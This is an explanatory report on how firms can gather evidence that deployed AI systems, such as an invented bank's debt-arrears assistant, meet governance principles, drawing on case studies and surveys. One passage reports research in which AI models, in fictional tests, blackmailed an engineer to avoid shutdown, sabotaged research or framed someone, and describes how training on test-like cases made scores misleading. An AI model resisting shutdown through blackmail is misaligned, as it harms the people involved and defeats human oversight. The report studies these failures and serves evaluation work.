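# From AI governance principles to evidence of how deployed AI systems behave

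## What do AI governance principles ask for, and what would show that they are met?

AI governance principles are general statements of how organisations should build and use artificial intelligence. Governments, international bodies, companies and professional associations have all written similar principles, which hold that AI should be fair, robust, transparent and safe, and that someone should be accountable for what it does. A principle such as "treat customers fairly" does not include a method for checking whether anyone has kept to it. An organisation that adopts one commits to how its AI will behave towards people, but needs separate evidence to show that the AI does behave that way.

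The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that works on economic and social policy. Its Recommendation contains five principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for law, human rights and democracy, which takes in fairness and privacy
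- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The Recommendation has no legal force. Countries that sign up make a political commitment to do their best.

Under the OECD's robustness principle, AI systems should function appropriately "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions" throughout their life. Under its accountability principle, the people and organisations that build or operate AI answer for its proper functioning, keep track of the data and decisions behind it, and manage its risks continuously. The OECD's text therefore covers behaviour in use, but it contains no threshold or test, and judging whether a system complies depends largely on how words like "appropriately" and "unreasonable" are interpreted. This was partly deliberate, since the OECD wanted a standard flexible enough to last in a fast-moving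 field.

The UK government published a similar list of five principles in March 2023: AI should be safe, secure and robust; it should be suitably transparent and explainable; it should be fair; somebody should govern it and answer for it; and people should be able to contest what it does and get redress. The government left each regulator to interpret the principles within its own remit. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, tied them to its existing rules. According to *The Financial Conduct Authority announces its approach to regulating AI*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK, the FCA matched fairness to the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and accountability to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives personally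 answerable.

### Why agreement on principles settles little

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argued that they agreed less than they appeared to. Their lists had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics, but AI development lacked supports that medicine has. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe the patient a legal duty of loyalty. They also have centuries of professional norms, working methods for turning principles into practice, and boards and courts that can punish them.

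Mittelstadt's argument about meaning matters most for anyone who wants to test a principle. People sincerely hold different, defensible readings of "fairness", and these readings lead to different requirements. The disagreement stays hidden until someone applies the word to a case. Wide support for a principle therefore does not extend to the specific rule a developer derives from it, so the developer has to justify that rule separately.

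Some studies have also tested whether codes of ethics change conduct. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, which found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work. It found an effect only where organisations built the code into their culture and enforced it. Another study found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. These are studies of people and professional codes, so they bear on corporate AI principles only by analogy.

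Part of Mittelstadt's argument is out of date because it predates the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024. It was also less applicable to banks, which need a licence and whose managers face real sanctions. But principles are still hard to translate into practice. When the FCA asked for views on testing AI in live markets, respondents noted a lack of guidance on how to apply and measure principles such as fairness and robustness. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) draws on 67 responses. Of these, 52 came from firms the FCA does not regulate, including consultancies and AI specialists that might hope to sell the missing guidance. The other 15 came from regulated firms, which had less to gain from reporting a gap.

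### A bank's assistant, and five things to keep apart

An invented British bank runs an assistant for customers who have fallen behind on payments. In a chat window, the assistant explains what they owe, asks about their circumstances, suggests a payment plan within limits the bank has set, and passes difficult cases to staff. The replies come from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. The bank buys the model from a vendor, but it wrote the model's instructions and connected it to account records and the policy on financial hardship. The assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month, so a failure that occurs in one of every thousand conversations happens 200 times a month.

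Real firms are trying similar uses of AI. Mortgage Soup's *FCA begins live testing programme to guide safe use of AI* reported that the first group of firms to test AI under the FCA's supervision is trying tools to support debt resolution, among other uses.

The bank has promised to treat customers in difficulty fairly. Several things separate that promise from knowing whether the bank keeps it, and people often confuse them with one another.

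| | What it is | For the bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A general statement of how to use AI, with no method of checking | "We treat customers in financial difficulty fairly" |
| Requirement | A statement specific enough that an observation could show a breach | If a customer mentions losing a job, the assistant explains the bank's hardship options and free debt advice before it proposes a repayment |
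| Control | Something the bank does to meet the requirement | An instruction to the model, plus a filter that blocks a repayment proposal if the information is missing |
| Record | A trace that the control operated | A signed approval of the instruction; a log entry each time the filter runs |
| Evidence of behaviour | Observations of what the assistant did | In a sample of last month's conversations with customers who mentioned losing a job, the share in which the information came first |

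The record and the evidence of behaviour are the easiest to confuse, because both can come from the same logs. If the filter searches each reply for the words "debt advice", it will pass a reply that tells the customer debt advice is a waste of time. The log will correctly show that the control ran, even though the customer got bad guidance.

A 2026 newsletter article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, says that policies and review boards "express intent, not proof". It recommends an audit trail showing who made each request, what data the system retrieved, which safeguards were in force, and which version of the model produced the answer. A transcript alone would not be enough, because it does not show whether a check ran. This is sensible advice for an auditor, but what the article calls proof is still a record of controls. The trail could be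 complete even if the reply was wrong or unkind, and someone would have to read the transcript and judge the reply to find out.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

The city of Amsterdam had a principle, a requirement, a control and thorough records, but its system still treated groups unequally. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which had unusual access to the project, gives a detailed account. The city wanted a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. An investigator could then demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city hoped to conduct fewer investigations, with more of them justified, and to avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

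Officials had to decide what "no bias" meant, and the choice mattered because two correct calculations suggested opposite biases in their original model. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones, which looks like bias against non-Dutch applicants. Among the people it flagged, however, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, which looks like bias against the Dutch. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. Observed results could then show whether the model failed that requirement.

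The city observed the model's behaviour by running it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. As a control to reduce this gap, the developers changed how much weight each past case carried in training, according to the applicant's nationality and the outcome. The gap almost disappeared when they tested the model again. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the city also audited the model extensively for bias, hired consultants, and sought the views of a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project.

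From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, and each was about as likely to uncover a problem as under the caseworkers' old process. The city stopped the pilot and later dropped the whole project because of both the results and political pressure.

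The reversal on nationality is more telling than the bias by sex, because the developers had corrected for nationality and seen the correction work in testing, whereas they had not tried to correct for sex. The figures warrant some caution. Data protection law kept Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual cases, so the city ran the newsroom's tests itself and returned totals, and it could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, the findings largely agree with the city's internal reports, and the city had little reason to make a project it had invested years in look worse.

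### The model and the system around it

Unlike Amsterdam, which built its own model, the bank buys one, so it has to be clear about what the vendor's assurances cover. An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is the model together with its instructions, data, tools, filters, users and human reviewers in one particular use. If the bank put the same model into its arrears assistant and into a tool for drafting job adverts, it would have two systems with very different risks. An editor could fix a muddled sentence in an advert in a minute, but a muddled sentence in a conversation about arrears might lead someone to miss a payment they could have postponed.

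Systems can also fail when the model performs well. The ISACA article describes an office assistant that correctly answers an employee's question about executive pay, but the access controls should have kept that data from the employee. Similarly, the bank's model might summarise the hardship policy without error, but from a document that the bank replaced in March.

This is why the FCA judges risk at the level of the system in use. In *AI Live Testing*, Towers (2026), writing as head of the FCA's data science unit, explains that the regulator thinks the risks and benefits of an AI application make sense only in the context of its specific use at the firm that deploys it. The FCA's view of the system therefore includes the model, the setting and its main risks, governance, the role of human staff, evaluation methods, and controls on inputs and outputs. The OECD's definition of a system is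 narrower and covers only the machine-based part.

The vendor's test results are therefore evidence about one component of the bank's system. Only the bank has the instructions, policies and customers that make up the rest, so only the bank can produce evidence about the whole system. It may have to do so with limited information about the vendor's component. Respondents told the FCA that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose known biases or margins of error, and that vendors continuously update large models without users being able to see the changes.

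### Tests, live use and the gap between them

Before launch, the bank's staff might write 500 imaginary conversations, run them through the assistant and mark the replies. This is a controlled test environment, where the tester chooses the inputs, the users and the conditions. In production, meaning live use where outputs affect real people, these depend on the customers. Some forget to mention the lost job, or mention it only in the ninth message. Others ask about a partner's account, or are frightened and type very little.

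Pre-deployment evaluation is testing done before a system goes live, and post-deployment monitoring is any measurement made afterwards. Either can use controlled tests or real cases, although people tend to associate the first with controlled tests and the second with real use. Amsterdam's trial on the 2021–22 applications used real cases before deployment. The bank could rerun its 500 imaginary conversations every week after launch. This would count as monitoring and might well detect a change in the vendor's model, but it would reveal nothing about kinds of customer that the staff had failed to imagine.

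On launch day, the bank's file might hold its AI principles, the risk committee's approval, the vendor's test results, a log showing that the filter works, and a good score on the 500 conversations. The principles commit the bank to how the assistant will behave in use, but the rest of the file covers documents or behaviour in tests. This material is useful because a bad score is a reason to delay the launch, and a missing approval may mean that nobody checked the instructions. But every item could be in order while the assistant left out debt advice for one in ten of the customers who needed it. To find out, the bank would have to sample real conversations, decide whether the customer in each one had disclosed hardship, and check what the assistant told them. With 200,000 conversations a month, the bank has plenty to sample, and most of the cost would come from judging them.

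## What do firms know about how their deployed AI behaves?

Three months after launch, the bank's risk committee might ask how often the assistant proposed a repayment to someone who had lost a job without first mentioning debt advice. If the answer is "we don't know", the cause could be any of these:

- **The bank collects no data.** It does not keep the conversations, or it does not know that staff are using AI for this work at all.
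- **The bank collects data, but nobody judges it.** It stores every transcript, but nobody has read a sample and marked which replies broke the requirement.
- **Somebody judges the data, but the result reaches no decision-maker.** An analyst finds that one reply in ten broke the requirement, and nobody with the power to change or stop the assistant acts on it.

A bank that has no transcripts needs to start keeping them. One with transcripts that nobody reads needs reviewers and a marking scheme, and one with findings that nobody acts on needs someone with the authority to intervene and an agreed threshold for doing so. Researchers have mostly studied what firms know by asking the people who build AI systems, so most of the evidence is self-reported.

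### How teams check agents in live use

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of live systems. The researchers studied agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out several steps and choose at least some of those steps themselves. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners. Fourteen of the teams had an agent in full production, and six had a pilot with real users. The researchers kept the survey answers about 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot, and they call all of these "deployed". Finance was one of the most common fields, covering 44% of the systems whose field they could identify.

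Every survey question was optional, so the number of answers varies a lot between questions. The study's main percentages therefore describe different groups of respondents, some of them small.

| Finding | Whom it describes |
|---|---|
| 74% use human review to evaluate their agent | 31 survey respondents, who could pick several methods |
| 75% have no formal benchmark | 15 of the 20 interviewed teams |
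| 68% let the agent take at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 60 survey respondents |
| 85% use closed-source models | 17 of the 20 interviewed teams |

In the paper's survey, 23 of 31 respondents (74%) included human review among the evaluation methods their teams used. About half used a model judge, a language model that grades the system's outputs, and 39% used both. The paper's summary describes this result as 74% of agents that "depend primarily on human evaluation", but the question didn't measure which method teams relied on most. Even with a random sample of 31, the true share of teams using human review could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

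Pan and colleagues define a benchmark as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. The 15 teams (75%) without one still learned about their agents from user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the team compares the results. The bank could use an A/B test to find out which version of its assistant leads more customers to agree a payment plan. But if both versions left out debt advice, the comparison would not reveal it.

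Teams had practical reasons for doing without benchmarks. Two teams spent months collecting and labelling data for their benchmarks. For an agent that processes insurance claims, the only feedback came late, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with existing software or human staff, and 26% said that no meaningful comparison existed.

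Instead, many teams limited the harm an agent could do. Nearly half of those who answered the question about steps let an agent take fewer than five before a person intervened. One agent that diagnoses computer failures could write reports for engineers but could not change the live system. These limits are sensible, but they are controls in the sense used earlier. An engineer who rejects one in five of the agent's suggestions learns something about its behaviour, but the firm learns it only if somebody records and counts the rejections.

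Two of the interviewed teams had a method that could produce such a count. A model judge scored its confidence in each response, and experts checked the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because it can expose wrong answers to which the judge gave high confidence scores.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is limited, and they do not offer their percentages as "fixed prevalence estimates". Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, the researchers found many participants through their own professional networks and events about agents, and some companies' policies may have prevented them from taking part. The researchers also set out to study systems that had reached users, so the sample provides little evidence about projects that firms abandoned. People who attend events on building agents probably evaluate their agents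 more carefully than the average firm does, so typical evaluation practice may be worse than the sample suggests.

Most governance principles concern bias, explainability and accountability, but the survey suggests that the people closest to the systems worry more about other problems. Of 29 respondents who ranked their difficulties, 11 put technical performance first, and only one chose the category covering those three subjects. A low rank does not show that a team has solved a problem, and many of these agents served employees rather than customers.

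### Live conversations that nobody reads

A firm can store a lot of data about live use and still not know whether the replies were good. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, found this at Microsoft, where they ran a survey and interviewed 26 people working on products built with language models. Privacy rules kept developers from reading customers' conversations, an arrangement staff called "eyes off". One interviewee asked how anyone could improve a product without seeing what people did with it.

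In production, teams counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, tracked how often the model apologised, and recorded whether users noticed a feature, tried it and kept what it produced. In the survey, 30% agreed that such live measures were weak signals of quality, and half reported a large gap between their testing and production measures. The bank would face the same problem if it counted every accepted payment plan as a success, because a customer might agree to a plan they could not afford.

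Some Microsoft teams had partly worked around the privacy rules by having a language model read the private conversations and report only a score. About a quarter of respondents had tried this, but two-thirds said that evaluations by language models were unreliable and often needed several attempts. A daily chart of such scores might reveal a sudden drop in quality, but it would be weak evidence that the assistant mentions debt advice 98% of the time, unless people had checked a sample of the scores.

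Testing before release was also laborious and uneven. In the survey, 77% reported manual effort in evaluation, and 36% agreed that teams lacked proper evaluation mechanisms or evaluated inconsistently. About 30% had adopted scheduled automatic tests, and 36% had systems that alerted them when something went wrong.

These figures come from one company, where Nahar and colleagues emailed 12,878 people and received only 332 responses, 182 of them about language models. The study is also two years old. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of agents for software engineering, notes that earlier interview studies of AI-based software predate the shift to agents. Better models may have made judges less erratic since then, but they have not removed the privacy rules. The bank may have an advantage over Microsoft here, because it can usually let authorised staff read conversations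 with its own customers.

The problem also exists outside large technology companies. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, held between February and May 2025, in organisations ranging from fewer than five people to more than 500. Seventeen collected feedback from users, but several doubted that simple ratings were worth much. One, who worked on a legal research tool, said an answer could go wrong in very specific ways and a thumbs-down did not reveal which.

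### Results that lead to no decision

Most of those 19 practitioners had some evaluation results, but 17 had trouble turning results into improvements. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap. The term covers two problems with different implications for a bank.

One difficulty is finding the cause of a problem. A young Black woman told a team building a training chatbot that it seemed patronising. The developers had not noticed this themselves and accepted that they needed to act, but they could not tell from her comment whether to change the bot's tone, its persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation. Scores could be just as unhelpful. A designer working on municipal services said that a 4.6 out of ten was hard to improve without knowing what had caused it. If the bank's assistant leaves out debt advice, the fault could lie in the instructions,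 an old version of the hardship policy, the filter or the model, or in several of these at once.

The other problem is that nobody has decided what to do about a bad result. A researcher at a company that makes case-management software asked her colleagues what they would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, a measure of how far its answers rest on the documents it retrieves. The best reply she got was that they would monitor for trends. When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered. A data scientist at another large firm described what happened when evaluators found faults late in development: "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." The faults then stayed in the product because nobody would pay to fix them.

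The bank needs a diagnosis to repair the assistant, but it can stop the assistant without one. If a sample shows that the assistant didn't mention debt advice to one in ten customers who said they had lost a job, a manager can send such customers to staff the same afternoon, while engineers look for the cause. Not knowing the cause is a poor reason to leave the assistant running unchanged. But the manager can act quickly only if someone has already decided what failure rate is too high and who may intervene.

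The figure of 17 out of 19 covers everyone who struggled to turn results into improvements, so it does not show that 17 firms ignored bad results. The clearest accounts of teams failing to act on results come from the two people just described. What people said about their work in the interviews may also differ from what they did.

Twelve participants in the study by Van der Maden and colleagues started with what they called "vibe checks", trying the system out and forming an impression. The researchers defend this informal testing as a necessary response to systems whose outputs vary and often have no single correct answer, whereas earlier researchers had treated it as a stopgap until better measures arrived. Their argument has some merit, since an experienced debt adviser may notice a cold or confusing reply that no existing measure would catch. One participant turned such reactions into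 written criteria that others could use. But a risk committee cannot learn from an impression how often something happens, and a second person cannot check it. The researchers come partly from human-computer interaction, which has long used interpretive methods, and they acknowledge that their background shapes their reading.

They advise teams to plan for failure before building. For each component, a team should write down the most likely fault, how it would notice the fault and what it could adjust. It should then change one thing at a time and record the effect. This would help the bank's engineers diagnose faults, but it would help less with the decision to stop, which depends on people outside the engineering team.

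In the original study of Microsoft teams, 76.6% of respondents reported manual effort, and 36.3% agreed that proper evaluation mechanisms were lacking. Van der Maden and colleagues misreport the first figure as the share of effort that teams spent on manual testing, and reverse the second by saying that only 36.3% had proper mechanisms. Anyone comparing these studies should take the Microsoft figures from the original.

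### Use that the firm never approved

So far the firm has known that it was running an AI system. But an employee in the bank's collections team could paste a customer's message into a public chatbot and send the customer the chatbot's reply. The bank's files would contain a letter in the employee's name and nothing to show that AI had written it. Even excellent evidence about the bank's approved assistant would not cover this use.

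None of the three studies of practice can show how common this is, because they all recruited people who build AI systems, not employees who quietly use somebody else's. As a result, they provide the least evidence about firms that collect no data. The best supported finding is that firms hold live data without judging it well. This appears both at Microsoft and in the more varied group of firms that van der Maden's team interviewed, and privacy rules and crude ratings explain how it happens. The evidence that firms judge results and then ignore them is vivid, but there is much less of it.

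Employees could easily use some agents on the market without approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It included only agents that people could use with little set-up and no software engineering skills. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. Six sent web traffic designed to look like that of a person using an ordinary browser. If an employee ran one of these six on the bank's internal web tools, the tools' logs might not distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's.

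Even with a ban, the bank would not know whether people were obeying it. The bank could ask staff what they use, without threatening to punish them for the answer, or check its network for connections to known AI services. It could also provide an approved tool that does the same job and keeps a record. All of these would miss an employee using a personal phone.

### What a buyer cannot see in the vendor's model

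Even for approved systems, firms usually lack information about the underlying model. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed-source models. Vendors don't disclose these models' internal parameters, and customers usually send text and receive text back. The other three teams chose open models because running costs were high or rules barred them from sharing sensitive data.

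*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 kinds of information they could make public. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the 2025 index used stricter criteria, kept only nine criteria unchanged and added new companies, and fewer developers agreed to submit reports. The 2025 scores are more useful as a guide to what buyers could find out at the time than as a measure of change.

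They could find out very little about training data. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed none of the five items on the data's properties, such as its size, languages and subjects. The bank might therefore be unable to tell whether its model had learned about debt mainly from British or American sources, although remedies for debt differ between the two countries. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions in its published tests, so a buyer cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

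Information about errors was also patchy. Twelve companies published test results on what their models could do, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those tests. Four published a pre-release risk assessment when the model came out, and three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than about risks because good capability results help sell a model, whereas disclosing risks could expose a company to lawsuits.

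All 13 companies published a log of changes to their models, but six did not disclose a versioning protocol, which explains how a company labels, replaces and retires versions. A change log lists only the changes a vendor has announced, so a buyer cannot use it to rule out others. Respondents also told the FCA about updates that users cannot see. One team in the agent study ran old models alongside new ones because upgrades could break its system.

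A firm that buys a finished agent may be buying it from a company other than the model's developer. Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and Staufer and colleagues found no information on outside testing for 23. Only four had a published safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. The gaps were largest for products sold to businesses, where about two-thirds of the safety information was missing.

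HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, lets its business customers build their own agents on a platform that automatically selects an OpenAI model. HubSpot said that an outside firm had tested the product's security, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. Customers cannot inspect how the model behaves, and HubSpot cannot anticipate every way customers will use their agents. Model developers can also have difficulty learning how their models are used. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed that they lacked information from customers about how much they used the models and for what.

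Both indices measure what companies make public. A product with no published safety results may have been tested extensively in private, and a large bank may obtain some of the results under a confidentiality agreement. Companies also have some choice over how much they disclose, since IBM scored 95 out of 100 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The bank could make disclosure a condition of buying, though this might rule out the model that performs best in the bank's own tests. Whatever the vendor withholds, the bank can still read what its assistant told customers last month, but it would find it much harder to work out why the assistant gave those answers or whether the same model will be answering next month.

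## Why do good test results fail to predict behaviour in use?

Suppose the bank's assistant mentioned debt advice in 96% of the imaginary test conversations where it should have, and the risk committee wants to use that figure to predict what customers will experience. AI researchers use "evaluation gap" to mean the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and how useful or risky it is in practice. Tests in controlled conditions often make systems look better than they are, although some make them look worse, so the rate with real customers could be lower or higher than 96%.

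Part of the gap can come from changes after the test, such as an update to the vendor's model. But a gap can exist on launch day even if the bank runs exactly the system it tested. The test may measure something other than the quality the bank cares about, or its cases may differ from real ones. Customers may leave out facts or misread replies. The model may also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

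### When the test measures something else

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, is meant to measure multi-step reasoning. A model's score is the share of its final answers that exactly match the correct ones. If the model has memorised some of the answers, its score will rise without any improvement in its reasoning.

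The bank wants to measure fair treatment, but its filter may only search the replies for the words "debt advice". If so, the 96% is an accurate measure of how often the replies contain those words but a poor measure of fairness.

This weakness is common in published tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Most of the papers (78%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 53% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and only 31% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

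The review covers papers up to 2024, so it may not describe the newest tests or those that companies keep private. Two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, many papers would have to be miscoded for the true figure to be a majority rather than "fewer than 10%".

Psychologists have long had ways to check construct validity, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of them to language models. Tests of the same ability should broadly agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The bank could ask an experienced debt adviser to mark replies from several versions of its assistant, then compare those marks with the count of mentions. If the version with the most mentions got the lowest marks, the bank should not use the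 count to choose between versions. The adviser's marks need checking too, because they might depend only on how polite or long the replies are.

Sometimes the answer format affects the score as much as the model's ability does. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature in ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that the feature understated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 responses to four written cases, each in 16 versions. The test required the model to choose one of four letters, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to an emergency department immediately, and did not let it ask questions.

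In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated how much such results depend on the test. They gave five models an asthma emergency 25 times in each of two formats. When the models had to choose a lettered answer, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times, Gemini 3 Flash six times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it every time. The other two models, both versions of Claude, recommended it every time in both formats.

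Free answers did not always score better, however. The researchers then ran six models on the original study's 60 basic cases. With the original wording and format, 81.8% of answers were acceptable, compared with 78.7% when the models gave free answers to messages written as a patient might write them. On the four emergencies, free answers seemed to understate the urgency 50% of the time, compared with 17% in the original format. But all of these apparent errors were recommendations to get care the same day, and the scale had no option between "within 24–48 hours" and "now". A doctor reviewed 23 answers, many of them chosen because they were hard to grade, and considered 20 safe.

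Fraile Navarro's team did not test ChatGPT Health, so these results do not rule out a fault in it. The original study may also have found a real weakness, because some of its 16 versions included misleading cues, such as a friend's reassurance. When the researchers gave Claude Opus all 16 versions of the original asthma emergency, it recommended emergency care in only seven. Such cues made errors more likely. A bad score is therefore worth investigating before anyone acts on it. If the bank's assistant fails 40 conversations, someone should read its replies before engineers rewrite its instructions.

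### Training for the test

A test can also become less informative when developers have trained a model on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had found that models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three such scenarios, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

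The researchers then generated thousands of scenarios similar to those in the test and trained the model on examples in which an AI behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour on the test only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%, and adding more of these examples reduced it to about 1%. But training on these test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits that covered a wider range of situations.

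The researchers also wrote training conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. These were much less like the test because the AI was no longer the one tempted to misbehave. With about a twenty-eighth as much data, the model did as well on the original test as it had after training on test-like cases, and it did better in the audits.

Anthropic released two models trained partly on the test-like scenarios. One, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training. The later models differed in other ways too, so the controlled experiments are better evidence of the cause. Anthropic ran all these tests on its own models, though it had little to gain from reporting that a product's good score was misleading. Its audits also cover a limited set of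 failures.

The same thing could happen at the bank if engineers kept adjusting the assistant's instructions until it passed all 500 conversations. Setting aside 100 of them at random would show whether the engineers had fitted the instructions to particular messages. It would not reveal the problem Anthropic found, because Anthropic's model also improved on scenarios that resembled its training examples. To catch it, the bank would have to set aside a whole kind of case. For example, it could hold back every conversation about bereavement and let the engineers work only on job loss and illness.

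### When the test cases differ from real ones

People who write tests often use whatever cases are easiest to find. Bean, Kearns and colleagues found that at least 27% of benchmarks relied partly on such convenience sampling. They give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles the larger numbers that are difficult for language models.

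Even if every test case is realistic, the results can mislead when the mix of cases differs from the mix in use. Suppose the assistant mentions debt advice to 99% of customers who say plainly that they have lost a job, but to only 70% of those who hint at it ("things have been different since March"). If 90% of the relevant test conversations contain a plain statement, the assistant will score about 96%. If only half of real customers in this position are so direct, the true rate will be about 85%, and the share who aren't told about debt advice will be almost four times what the test suggested.

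The bank could correct for this by weighting each kind of conversation by how often it occurs in real use. It could estimate those weights from a sample of live conversations, but it has none before launch.

A well-known example is a model that the health record software company Epic developed to warn hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported AUROC scores between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported a score of 0.63 on about 38,000 hospital stays there. At the alert level they studied, the model missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

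Different patients are only one possible reason for the drop from Epic's figures. The researchers also counted only the warnings that came before sepsis began, because a later warning gives a doctor little new information. The drop therefore partly reflects a stricter view of what the model was meant to do, which is a matter of construct validity.

More recently, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven language models on the records of 39,375 emergency patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, from June 2024 to July 2025. Doctors had already sorted these patients by urgency when they arrived. The two best models, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the same urgency level as the doctors for 61.7% of patients. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, they scored 0.47 out of 1, while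 ChatGPT-5 Instant did much worse.

That 61.7% is not directly comparable with the 81.8% that Fraile Navarro's team found on written cases, because the two studies used different models and scales. Also, 24 of the 60 written cases allowed more than one correct answer, and the Greek doctors could see the patients, whereas the models had only records. Still, the Greek study has an advantage over most tests, because its cases include whichever patients arrived. People who write test cases usually make sure that each has a defensible answer, which leaves out many of the ambiguous patients doctors might disagree about.

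Results from tests on real records can also fail to hold in use. Amsterdam removed a bias from its welfare model and tested the corrected model on real applications, but the model showed the opposite bias among later applicants.

### When people change the result

In the tests described so far, the model received a complete case and gave a final answer. In many real uses, a person decides what to tell the model and what to do with its reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much difference this makes. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

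Three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

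| Stage | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model receives the full written scenario | 95% on average |
| The model talks with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| The participant gives a final answer | Under 34.5% for every model |

On their own, the models chose the right course of action in 56% of cases. Participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the group without a chatbot. That group was significantly better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times those of the participants using the models.

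The table shows two separate losses. The first arose partly because participants left out necessary information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of it, and more details emerged later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

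The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct. Participants had to choose among them, and their final lists were barely more accurate than the models' suggestions. Some participants also judged the advice by how confident the model seemed.

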